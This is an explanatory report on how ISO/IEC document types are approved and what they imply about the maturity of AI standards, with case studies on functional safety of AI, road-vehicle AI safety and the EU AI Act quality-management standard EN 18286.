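# ISO document types and the dispute over whether AI standards are mature enough for regulation

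## What the four ISO document types mean and how each is approved

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical documents that companies, laboratories and governments use as common rules. Their members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom, which send experts to committees and vote on drafts. SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) is the committee for artificial intelligence (AI). It is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. The European counterparts of ISO and IEC are CEN and, for electrical technology, CENELEC. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes European standards on AI, including those intended to support the EU's AI Act.

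European standards can have a legal effect that ISO and IEC documents lack on their own. A harmonised standard is a European Standard that a European standards body adopts at the European Commission's request to support EU law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Companies can still show compliance in other ways. An ISO or IEC document can gain this legal effect in Europe only if it becomes a European Standard and the Commission cites it.

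People disagree about whether AI standards are mature enough to use in regulation, and they often cite a document's type as evidence. "Mature" can mean that engineers have settled the methods, that a document fits the law, or that enough parties have agreed to it in time. How much can be inferred about any of these from the type depends on how committees choose it and what vote approval requires.

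### Stages and votes

ISO and IEC set the rules in Part 1 of their Directives. The 21st edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) is the first to give both organisations a single set of procedures. Rossi (2026), ISO's director of standardization and technical policy, wrote in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that the new edition would replace the previous Directives and the separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1 on 5 October 2026.

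A national body can join a committee as a P-member, which participates actively and must vote, or as an O-member, which observes and may comment. A P-member that misses a required ballot gets a reminder. If it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an O-member. In SC 42, as in every subcommittee of a joint committee, each country has one vote.

An International Standard (IS) starts as a proposal that the P-members vote on. In the preparatory stage, a working group writes a working draft. In the committee stage, national bodies comment on successive committee drafts until the chair finds that they have reached consensus. All national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on an enquiry draft and, in the approval stage, six weeks to vote on a final draft. The final vote is skipped if the enquiry draft passes and the committee wants no technical changes.

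The other three types are the Technical Specification (TS), the Publicly Available Specification (PAS) and the Technical Report (TR). Each is approved by a single eight-week ballot, without an enquiry, and only the votes of P-members count.

| Type | Purpose | May it contain requirements? | Vote to start | Vote to publish | Required stages | Maximum life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Agreed rules, guidelines or characteristics for general use | Yes | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Proposal, preparatory, committee (the chair may omit it), enquiry, approval (unless the enquiry draft passes unchanged) | None |
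| Technical Specification | A subject still under development, or a draft that failed to become an International Standard | Yes | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Proposal, preparatory, approval | None |
| Publicly Available Specification | An urgent market need | Yes | Simple majority of P-members voting; for an outside organisation's document, the chair can open the final ballot | Simple majority of P-members voting | Approval | Six years |
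| Technical Report | Information, such as a survey, the state of the art or the reasons behind a standard | No | Simple majority of P-members voting | Simple majority of P-members voting | Preparatory, approval | None |

New work also requires at least four P-members to nominate experts, or five in a committee with 17 or more P-members. This minimum does not apply to documents that a committee takes over from outside, and the technical management board can accept fewer P-members when only a few countries have the knowledge.

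### Three ballots

Suppose 30 P-members vote on a text containing requirements, 20 for and 10 against. Exactly two-thirds are in favour, so the committee can publish the text as a Technical Specification. The text fails as an International Standard because a third of the votes are negative and the limit is a quarter.

The one-quarter limit on votes against, however, applies to all votes cast, and every national body may vote on the enquiry draft and the final draft, even if it has never joined the committee. If ten such bodies all vote yes, the opposition falls from 10 votes out of 30 to 10 out of 40, which is exactly a quarter, and the text passes. An International Standard therefore needs at least two votes in favour for every vote against among the P-members, and at least three for every vote against overall. When only P-members vote, the threshold is therefore 75%, not the two-thirds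 that people usually quote.

Votes from outside the committee can also defeat a draft. If 24 P-members vote for a text and 6 vote against, it has 80% support in the committee. If three outside bodies then vote no and no others vote, the opposition rises to 9 out of 33, or 27%. The text would fail as an International Standard but have more than enough support to pass as a Technical Specification.

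If the vote were 16 for and 14 against, the 53% majority would be enough only for a Technical Report or a Publicly Available Specification. To publish a Technical Report, the committee would have to remove every requirement, recommendation and permission. A Publicly Available Specification could keep the requirements, but only an urgent market need would justify it. According to Rossi, the 2026 changes removed the option of publishing a failed International Standard as either document.

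Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes sent without a technical comment (for a Technical Report, without a justification). If four of the ten opponents in the first example had sent no technical comments, the count would be 20 to 6, with 23% against, and the text would pass as an International Standard without outside help. ISO/IEC encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack experts or agreement at home. The approval criteria set no minimum number of votes, so a text could become an International Standard with six votes for and two against if everybody else abstained.

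### Consensus without a veto

Before an International Standard goes to these ballots, the committee's chair has to judge whether the P-members have reached consensus. ISO/IEC Guide 2 defines consensus as general agreement, with no "sustained opposition" on a matter of substance from any important group concerned, after a process that tries to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. The definition includes a note that consensus need not mean unanimity.

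One determined opponent cannot block a text, since ISO/IEC states that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". An objection counts as sustained opposition only if an important part of the interests concerned maintains it, at meetings with minutes, and it is incompatible with the committee's consensus. The committee's leadership decides, case by case, who the concerned interests are and whether the objection qualifies. If it does not, the leadership records it and carries on; otherwise, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but need not succeed. When the leadership doubts whether consensus exists on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may be enough to send it to enquiry. The objectors can appeal.

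The concept also has no place in the national ballots, where a country's no at the enquiry or approval stage counts as one negative vote, however long it has held its view. Consensus entitles a dissenter only to a hearing, and since the judgement rests entirely with the committee's leadership, an outsider has little means of checking how strong the remaining objections were.

### How a stalled standard becomes a Technical Specification

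A committee can choose a Technical Specification from the start because the subject is still developing. Under clause 2.5.10, it may also consider publishing one if it cannot resolve the technical issues in an International Standard project in time, while it waits for agreement. Strict time limits make this option attractive. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, or the enquiry stage by six months before that limit. An International Standard project can get one extension of up to 12 months.

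A project can also produce a Technical Specification after a failed enquiry vote. Under clause 2.6.4, the chair, after consulting the project's leaders and the central office, can hold another enquiry vote on a revised draft, return the draft to the committee for comments, cancel the project if the committee agrees, or move to a draft Technical Specification. The last option is quick because the draft goes straight to the eight-week approval ballot. If the final draft of a standard fails, clause 2.7.7 similarly allows the committee to resubmit a modified text, cancel the project or publish a Technical Specification.

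In the 20 to 10 ballot, the text would become an International Standard if ten other countries took an interest and voted yes. If they stayed away, the same text, with the same supporters and opponents on the committee, could become a Technical Specification, although nothing about the subject had changed. The label TS can therefore mean that the subject is young, that countries failed to agree, or both, because countries often disagree about methods when the methods are new. The label doesn't show which applies, so a reader needs the project's history. After an enquiry, the committee's secretariat has to prepare a report for the national bodies with the votes, the comments and the response to each comment.

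### Do the types form a ranking?

Some Technical Specifications were first proposed as International Standards but failed to win approval. Many people nonetheless treat the document types as successive stages, and some ISO committees describe their own work that way. *About ISO Documents*, from ISO/TC 204, the committee on intelligent transport systems, describes an International Standard as stable and a Technical Specification as covering a new topic and "typically elevated" to an International Standard at its first or second review. This may well be how that committee's documents usually develop, but the description omits Technical Specifications that began as failed International Standards.

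The rules give some basis for ranking an International Standard above a Technical Specification. Both may contain requirements, but the International Standard needs wider support. ISO and IEC also allow competing Technical Specifications with different technical solutions, provided none conflicts with an existing International Standard, so a Technical Specification can exist before a field has settled on one solution. Converting a Technical Specification into an International Standard takes a two-thirds vote of the P-members to begin, and the text must then pass the ballots for an International Standard.

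A Technical Report has a different function from the other three document types, so it cannot be ranked with them. Some reports survey a subject on which nobody is ready to write requirements. Others explain the reasons for requirements in an International Standard, and their subject may be thoroughly settled. ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI, is a Technical Report, so nobody can conform to it, but its contents are not necessarily weak. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, is an International Standard and contains requirements, but its status does not establish that they are the ones a given law needs.

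A Publicly Available Specification also doesn't fit the ladder, because its distinguishing feature is urgency. ISO likens it to a Technical Specification in its online help page on the document types, but credits it with "broader consensus", either within a working group or within an outside organisation. Yet it needs only a simple majority of the P-members voting, while a Technical Specification needs two-thirds. The text with the 16 to 14 vote could therefore become a Publicly Available Specification but not a Technical Specification. Perhaps ISO means that the people who wrote the specification agree closely among themselves. But a working group or an industry consortium is a narrower circle than the national bodies, so the ballot is a better guide for a regulator who wants to know how widely countries accept a text.

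All four document types are approved by shares of votes, and none of the thresholds measures whether a method works. Technical quality influences approval indirectly, through the judgement of the national bodies and the comments that must accompany a negative vote. Some committees also test methods across several laboratories while they write a document. ISO and IEC pause the project's timeline during such tests, but they do not make a successful result a general condition of publication. A committee could agree overwhelmingly on a procedure that turns out to be ineffective, or split over an effective one because it favours some countries' industries.

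### Review periods and stability dates

Earlier editions of the rules gave more support to the idea that the types form a ladder, because the types differed in how long a document could stand. Under the rules ISO/IEC (2024) published for JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, a committee had to review an International Standard within five years and could confirm it any number of times. It had to review a Technical Specification within three years, and the rules recommended confirming it only once and keeping it for no more than six years. The review was meant, if possible, to reach the agreement needed for an International Standard. Technical Reports had no fixed review period. JTC 1 could also declare an International Standard "stabilized", meaning mature and not expected to need further maintenance, but only after at least one five-year review cycle without changes. Technical Specifications and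 Technical Reports could not be stabilized.

Publicly Available Specifications lasted three years in ISO, with one extension of up to three more, and two years in IEC, with one extension of up to two more. JTC 1 did not use the type, though it had a similarly named process, "PAS transposition", for turning outside specifications into International Standards. The fact that SC 42 published no Publicly Available Specifications under those rules is therefore not evidence of how urgent the market found AI standards. The 2026 clause contains no exception for JTC 1, so SC 42 can presumably use the type now.

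The new edition also removes most differences in lifespan. Each document gets a stability date, the end of the period in which users can expect it to stay unchanged. For the first edition of an International Standard, a Technical Specification or a Technical Report, the date can be at most five years away. The committee can then confirm the document any number of times, for up to 12 years each time. Only the Publicly Available Specification keeps a fixed limit of six years, by which time it must become another type of document or ISO and IEC withdraw it. According to Rossi, committees start to apply stability dates on 1 May 2027.

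From then on, a document can remain a Technical Specification for decades without anyone trying to promote it. Its committee must set the stability date according to "the maturity of the subject matter" and any changes it foresees, so the date indicates more directly than the document type how settled the committee thinks the subject is. ISO and IEC publish the date on their websites.

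## Functional safety of AI: from Technical Report to Technical Specification

Many machines have protective functions. For example, a press stops when a hand breaks a light beam, and a boiler shuts down when its pressure gets too high. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on such functions working when needed. The international series IEC 61508 contains the basic rules for functions that rely on electrical, electronic and programmable parts. Some industries have their own standards, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

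A protective function can fail because a component wears out or because someone made a mistake in the design. Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 deals with it mainly by controlling how people develop it. Engineers specify what the function must do, write code to meet the specification and test the code against it. Machine learning doesn't follow this sequence, because nobody writes down the rule by which the model recognises, for example, a hand. Instead, developers choose training data and a measure of error, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the error is small.

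Established functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade it. ISO and IEC addressed this gap in January 2024 with TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The report describes the risks of using AI in protective functions and available methods for reducing them, but it contains no requirements.

In June 2024 India issued the same text as an "Indian Standard". The foreword to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) describes it as identical to the ISO/IEC document. According to the foreword, readers should replace "International Standard" with "Indian Standard" wherever the words refer to the document itself, although ISO and IEC never made it an International Standard. The Indian number, IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469, keeps the letters TR, but someone searching a national catalogue by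 title could easily mistake the document for a set of requirements.

### Why learned models are hard to test

According to the text shared by ISO/IEC and the Bureau of Indian Standards, most of the difficulty comes from models that learn from data. A tester of conventional software can check the code against each line of the specification. For a learned model, the training data replace the specification, so the tester has no individual statements to check the model against. If the data omit an important case, the model cannot learn it.

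Testers cannot check an AI system's countermeasures one at a time. In conventional safety engineering, each hazard has its own countermeasures, and engineers usually design them not to interfere with one another. But if a developer adds night-time images to the training data so that a camera system will recognise people in the dark, the new images may also change how the system behaves in daylight, and no test can isolate their effect.

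Test coverage is limited for a related reason. Testers derive some tests from the structure of the problem and others from the structure of the code. In conventional software the two structures partly match, which keeps the number of tests manageable. Most learned models lack this match, and many existing techniques, including some in functional safety standards, work poorly on them or not at all.

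A learned model can seem unpredictable even when its computation is deterministic. Its environment may have too many possible states to test them all, and good results on a sample do not guarantee a sensible response to the next case. ISO/IEC describe this as a new type of uncertainty, beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments.

Finally, conditions change after testing. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, for example because a technician fits a new sensor with a different voltage. In concept drift, the correct answer for a given input changes. If a factory speeds up a machine, a distance that used to be safe for the operator may now be too short, but the model will still classify it as safe. Retraining can correct both kinds of drift, but it changes behaviour engineers have already tested, so they must plan for reassessment from the start.

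ISO/IEC describe two broad ways to verify a learned model despite these problems. Engineers can try to extract understandable rules from it, which is usually harder, or judge it indirectly by examining how developers built it. They can also add a conventional system that takes over when the AI leaves safe limits. A human supervisor may help less than such a system. In one of the report's examples, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes control because the car seems to be driving too carefully.

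### Classes of AI technology and the three-stage principle

TR 5469 gives an example of a scheme that sorts AI technology by how far engineers can show that it is safe. Class I technology fits existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report came out.

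The classes apply to components, so one system can contain components of different classes. In a neural network, the C++ libraries that carry out the calculations belong to Class I, because engineers can review them like any other code. The trained model is more likely to belong to Class II or III, although a simple linear model whose parameters an engineer has set by hand can be in Class I.

How the model is used also matters. If a camera with a neural network decides when to stop a robot arm, the network is part of the safety function. If it only slows the arm earlier, so that a conventional light curtain has to act less often, its influence is indirect. In both uses, a Class III model has no known route to acceptance. A developer can use such a model only if it has no effect on the safety function, for instance because it is isolated from the protective software.

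ISO/IEC propose a three-stage "realization principle" for technology that existing standards do not fully cover. The stages are acquiring data, deriving knowledge (including by training) from the data and human expertise, and processing inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, find methods for achieving them and set criteria for accepting the results.

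For the robot's camera, the developers might want the data to cover every lighting condition on the site, and so require a minimum number of images of each. At the training stage, they might limit how many more people the model may miss when the images are noisy. At the output stage, they might require the arm to stop within a set time whenever an image looks unfamiliar. They must then argue that these criteria together keep the risk acceptable, for example "as low as reasonably practicable". The report explains how to structure this argument, but the developers have to determine the numerical limits themselves.

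### The Technical Specification

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this material into requirements. BSI proposed it in *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, on the grounds that existing standards do not cover safety-critical AI comprehensively, which makes the technology difficult for industries to adopt. According to ISO/IEC's later proposal for the accompanying guidance, *Artificial intelligence*, SC 42 is writing the series jointly with SC 65A, the IEC subcommittee for functional safety.

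The series has three parts: Part 1 is for requirements, Part 2 for guidance and Part 3 for examples. The committee registered ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* on 6 May 2024. Developers are to use its requirements together with existing functional safety standards, according to the German standards institute's project summary, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Almost two years later, Part 3 had reached the committee stage. The comment period on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, and the ballot on publication comes later.

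Much of TR 5469 already reads like a list of instructions. One sentence begins, "Components containing AI technology are inspected for sources of data drift". The odd wording presumably results from the ban on requirements and recommendations in Technical Reports. Changing "are inspected" to "shall be inspected" would be enough to make the sentence a requirement. A company could then fail to conform, which would matter to a regulator, but the change would not reflect any new knowledge about how to detect drift.

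### Road vehicles

The committee for road vehicles chose a different document type, the Publicly Available Specification (PAS), for much the same subject. It published ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or PAS 8800, on 13 December 2024. According to the project proposal, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the document was meant to fill gaps in ISO 26262 and build on TR 5469, then still in preparation.

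The proposal gives no reason for choosing a Publicly Available Specification. The official reason for using that type is an urgent market need, and the committee may also have wanted the easier vote. Development was not especially quick, however, since ISO (2021) presented the project to a United Nations working party on vehicle regulation in September 2021, more than three years before publication.

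ISO now plans to replace PAS 8800 with an International Standard, ISO 8800. The committee marked PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. It had considered writing a new Publicly Available Specification in two parts but dropped both proposals, one of them on 16 March, according to ISO. By then *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* had become a preliminary project for an International Standard. On 7 October the committee registered Part 1, on definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements, as full projects. Part 2 is to cover any AI technology and any application in series-production vehicles, and later parts can add requirements for particular methods such as machine learning.

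The planned change of type is weak evidence that the methods have matured, because the six-year limit would have forced the committee to convert PAS 8800 or lose it by December 2030 anyway. The plans for measurement are more informative. In June 2026 the same subcommittee began a Technical Report, which DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* lists as ISO/AWI TR 25026. The general requirements are going into the document type with the strictest approval rule, while the methods for measuring safety are going into a type that cannot contain requirements. The committee may just want a supplement to the standard, but the split would also make sense if its members found it easier to agree on a process than on a test.

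### Can anyone standardise the tests?

A standard test is useful only if different laboratories can apply it and get consistent results. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that AI makes this difficult. The same model can give different outputs for the same input. Laboratories can suppress the variation by fixing the random seeds and controlling the hardware and software, but the results may then be poor evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Models can often score well on benchmarks through superficial pattern matching, and a small shift in the data can cause a large drop in performance.

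Generative models are even harder to test, because harmful behaviour can depend on complicated interactions between prompts and software tools. Testers have to run many related tests and simulated attacks. It is difficult to describe these precisely enough for two laboratories to get similar results, and the techniques keep changing. Developers also update models frequently, so a single test before launch is not enough.

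Bisconti and Galisai nevertheless want standards now and propose a looser definition of reproducibility. Outputs could differ, provided that the measured properties stayed stable under controlled variation. A laboratory would take a baseline measurement with seeds and versions fixed, then vary the conditions and report how much the results changed.

They would also have general standards set the process, the types of tests and the evidence a developer must keep, and leave each sector to set its own thresholds. For example, a general standard might define tests of how a model handles unfamiliar data. A medical standard could then set the minimum share of sick patients a triage system must detect, and a railway standard could use the same tests with different limits.

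This answers the objection that no single error rate suits every use. It addresses the problem with benchmarks less well, because two laboratories can agree closely on a score that has little to do with accidents, and a sector would have no sound basis for setting a threshold on that score. Where the right threshold is unknown, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages and monitoring it. That is hard to accept for a protective function, because its failures can injure people. They accept that such requirements would not solve AI safety in general, but expect them to let assessors compare systems and hold companies to their claims.

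### NIST's view of which topics are ready

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to judge readiness by topic in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), which sorts topics into three groups.

| NIST's assessment | Topics |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology and taxonomy; measurement methods and metrics; information about the origin of digital content; risk-based management; security and privacy; transparency between developers, deployers and users about systems and data; training data practices; incident response and recovery plans |
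| Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity | Measuring the resources that AI models consume; conformity assessment; datasets for testing and evaluation |
| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Interpretability and explainability; arrangements for people and AI systems to work together; measuring the performance and resource use of AI hardware |

NIST based the groups on how urgent a standard was and how much international work would improve it, as well as on scientific maturity, and it applied all its criteria qualitatively. Conformity assessment is in the middle group mainly because assessors need finished standards to assess against.

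NIST put a topic in the top group if at least one part of it was ready, so the inclusion of measurement methods does not necessarily contradict Bisconti and Galisai. The ready parts included general methods, such as showing that a test measures what it is supposed to, and practices for testing bias. NIST thought more research might be needed on simulated attacks, on measuring whether safeguards work, and on which tests are most effective for risks to safety. Functional safety depends heavily on the last two. NIST also considered process-based frameworks especially important while the metrics for performance standards were missing, which is close to Bisconti and Galisai's position. It warned that a standard that gets ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

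The assessment dates from July 2024. The April 2025 reissue of *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) made only minor editorial updates. Since March 2025 NIST has been writing "zero drafts", detailed texts that it will offer to standards bodies as a starting point. It released a public draft on documenting models and datasets in July 2026. At the end of that month, its text on testing was still an outline of a general framework that will not focus on specific methods.

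It is also hard to tell whether a standard has worked. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) found no shared method for measuring how AI standards affect innovation and trust.

### What requirements in TS 22440 would show

TS 22440 will pass its ballot only if at least two-thirds of the P-members voting accept it. Approval would be some evidence that the methods are mature, because the AI specialists and functional safety engineers writing it together have reason to object to requirements that nobody can meet. The strength of that evidence would depend on what the requirements are.

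The committee could use TR 5469 to write a clause requiring developers to choose desirable properties for each of the three stages, select methods and justify their choices. This would not require any advance in testing, and an auditor could check that the developer had followed the clause. The committee could instead prescribe a test for systems that detect people, specifying how much results may vary between laboratories and what proportion of people a system must miss to fail. It would need results from trials to justify those numbers.

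If the specification names adequate methods for models that engineers would have put in Class III of AI technology in 2024, the methods have advanced. If it names none, the change from Technical Report to Technical Specification will mainly show that countries agreed to make existing advice binding on anyone who claims to conform.

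## Quality management: why an International Standard did not suffice for the EU AI Act

In December 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which an organisation controls its development or use of AI. Auditors can certify an organisation against it. It is a full International Standard, so it had to meet the strictest approval rules.

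Article 17 of the EU's AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (roughly, the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) to run a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act. High-risk uses include hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate for showing compliance with Article 17, but the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for a new standard. They adopted it in July 2026 as EN 18286, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

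### Risks to the organisation and risks to people

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explained in a 2024 policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, that international work on AI tended to protect the objectives of the organisations that use it, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The JRC concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act, and the Commission gives much the same reason for requesting a new standard.

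Suppose a company sells recruitment software that wrongly rejects many older applicants. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company sets its own objectives for AI and decides which risks to those objectives it will accept. If it mainly wants to keep its clients and avoid lawsuits, it may rate the problem as minor, because few rejected applicants find out why they were rejected. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if it never harms the company.

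ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and societies, but each organisation largely decides how much weight to give the results. An organisation could therefore conform to the standard and still accept a risk to applicants that the Act does not allow.

JTC 21, the European committee, built the Act's priorities into the definitions in prEN 18286, the draft of the new standard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm includes interference with people's fundamental rights. Quality means fulfilling regulatory requirements and excludes customers' expectations, which are part of quality in the general standard ISO 9001.

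The JRC also wanted a system centred on the product, from the first idea to monitoring after sale, whereas the international documents centred on the organisation. An annex to the draft shows where this made a difference by comparing the draft's clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. Most have a counterpart, except the strategy for regulatory compliance and the clause on operation and control, which covers monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

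Elsewhere, JTC 21 adapted the clauses on management's responsibilities, quality policy and objectives from ISO/IEC 42001, and copied the rules for documenting nonconformities unchanged. The committee would be unlikely to have reused these methods if it had thought them immature. ISO/IEC 42001 fell short because it served a different purpose.

### Which documents can have legal effect

Article 40 of the AI Act grants the presumption of conformity only for cited harmonised standards, or parts of them. Under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, only a European Standard can be a harmonised standard.

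A document's type matters in law here. The Regulation treats the Technical Specifications and Technical Reports of CEN and CENELEC as "European standardisation deliverables", a separate category from European Standards. The Commission may request them, but it cannot cite them as harmonised standards. If CEN and CENELEC adopted TS 22440 on functional safety as a Technical Specification, its requirements would give no presumption of conformity, however good they were. The same applies to CEN ISO/TS 24971-2, on machine learning in medical devices, which the Estonian standards body lists in its catalogue (EVS, 2026). CEN and CENELEC are also planning a Technical Report, CEN/CLC/TR 18347, which explicitly states that it gives no presumption of conformity.

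When the Commission requests a standard, CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international text as it stands, adapt it or write their own. They have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which EVS lists as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, valid from 1 April 2026. Adoption gave the text the right document type by making it a European Standard as well as an International Standard, but it still did not do what the Commission had asked for. When EN 18286 came out some months later, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced it as the first standard in support of the AI Act.

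The European Commission does not cite every European Standard that was requested. CEN prepared EN ISO 20387:2020, on biobanks, in response to a request under other EU legislation, but the Commission did not cite it because it lacked an Annex Z, the table that links a standard's clauses to the legal requirements they are meant to cover.

The JRC brief also says that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support the presumption. This excludes all Technical Reports. A European Standard can consist of guidance too, in which case it would be the right type of document but contain nothing for a provider to conform to. The JRC also warned that a long list of requirements would be "highly counterproductive" if they were abstract or left too much open.

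### How the JRC judged maturity

The JRC had begun rating standards before the Act was final. *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023) examined eight documents from the standards arm of IEEE, an international association of engineers. Two experts reviewed each document independently, using the same questionnaire, then agreed on a joint assessment. The experts asked whether the document dealt with AI and applied across sectors, whether it was mature and detailed enough for a provider to use, and how easily a provider could comply with it and an assessor could check compliance. They also scored how well it covered the relevant articles of the proposed Act, from 0 to 1, roughly by multiplying breadth by depth.

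The gap analysis drew on discussions in a JTC 21 advisory group, which had adopted stricter criteria than earlier studies. The group excluded documents without normative content, such as Technical Reports, and documents that might not be mature before the Act came into force. A topic therefore counted as a gap if ISO and IEC had published only Technical Reports on it, however good those reports were.

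Formal status was a poor guide to the scores. IEEE 7000, on ethical concerns in system design, was a published standard already in use, while P7003, on bias, was an early draft with unfinished sections. Both scored 0.56 for risk management, although P7003 dealt only with risks from bias. IEEE 7000 also had a weakness similar to that of ISO/IEC 42001. It let users choose the ethical values, so following it did not guarantee attention to the risks in the Act.

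P7001, a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency for different audiences, such as ordinary users and accident investigators. Soler Garrido and colleagues called it mature and considerably detailed, and scored it 0.75 for record-keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for information to users. But the highest levels require explanations of a system's decisions that providers might be able to produce only with experimental research methods, if at all. The draft mostly omits how to produce them, implicitly assuming that suitable techniques exist. It was also unclear how an assessor could check the most demanding explanations, such as those in natural language.

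A committee can thus write a clear and stable requirement before anyone knows how to meet it reliably. Researchers may also improve explanation methods without any change to the standard. NIST still put explainability in its least ready group in 2024. The problem was limited for the AI Act because the proposed law did not require P7001's highest levels, and the Commission's draft request to the standards bodies asked for consolidated, robust methods. Soler Garrido and colleagues recommended using the simpler levels.

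A second JRC study that year, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), found that the international standards JTC 21 was considering covered the Act's requirements only partially. JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the gaps. By 2024 its programme had grown to 37 activities, and the JRC expected a small set of mostly European documents to supply most of the general requirements.

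### From enquiry to the Official Journal

JTC 21 sent prEN 18286 to enquiry, the first of the two national ballots, in October 2025. It was the first standard developed by the committee itself for the Act to get that far. Adam Leon Smith reported in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it reached this stage before ISO/IEC 24970, an international draft on logging that had reached consensus but was still waiting for its ballot. prEN 18286 has no normative references, so users need no other document to conform to it. This probably helped, because several of the standards it is designed to work with were unfinished.

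| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Draft goes to enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286:2026 |
| 3 August 2026 | Estonia's national version becomes valid |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal publishes Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cites the standard |

The closing date of the vote comes from iTeh's catalogue of standards, and the dates of adoption and citation come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. JTC 21 revised the text before publication. The draft's scope covered organisations that provide AI systems in general, while the published scope is aimed primarily at those that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service.

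Once CEN and CENELEC adopt a European Standard, their members must adopt it unchanged as a national standard. The enquiry draft's cover lists members from 34 countries, including some outside the EU. Serbia, for example, must adopt EN 18286 even though the AI Act does not apply there.

EN 18286 needed a separate Commission decision to have legal effect in the EU. Commission officials had attended JTC 21's meetings as observers but drafted nothing. Under its procedure, the Commission reviews a standard's substance after publication and cites it only if it accurately reflects the law. EN 18286 was already a finished European Standard, but it gave no presumption of conformity during the three months between its adoption and its citation on 14 October. Neither its methods nor the level of agreement behind it changed in that time. By the date of citation, the European Parliament and Council's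 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had postponed the main duties for high-risk systems.

### What Annex ZA covers

Annex ZA links the standard's clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption of conformity applies only where the annex makes such a link. The enquiry draft contained the following version, which JTC 21 could still change before publication.

| Provision of the AI Act | Subject | Clauses in the draft |
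|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Drawing up technical documentation | 8.7.1 |
| Article 17(1), first sentence | Having a quality management system | 4.1–4.4, 5.1, 5.3.1–5.3.3; only for obligations covered by Article 17 |
| 17(1)(a) | Strategy for compliance, including changes to systems | 4.4, 9.3.1–9.3.3 |
| 17(1)(b) | Design | 8.3.1, 8.3.2 |
| 17(1)(c) | Development and quality control | 8.4 |
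| 17(1)(d) | Testing and validation | 8.4 |
| 17(1)(e) | Choice of standards and other technical specifications | 4.4 |
| 17(1)(f) | Data management | 8.5 |
| 17(1)(g) | Risk management | 8.1; only with a risk management system that complies with Article 9 |
| 17(1)(h) | Monitoring after sale | 9.4 |
| 17(1)(i) | Reporting serious incidents | 9.5 |
| 17(1)(j) | Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 |
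| 17(1)(k) | Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 |
| 17(1)(l) | Resources, including security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 |
| 17(1)(m) | Responsibilities of managers and staff | 5.3.1–5.3.3 |
| Article 17(2) | Proportionality to the provider's size | Not covered |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | 9.4 |

The table covers every item that Article 17(1) requires in a quality management system, but it qualifies two of the entries. The first sentence of Article 17(1) calls for a system that ensures compliance with the whole Act, but the table limits the presumption of conformity to what Article 17 itself covers. For risk management, clause 8.1 is enough only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9, and the provider has to establish that compliance by other means.

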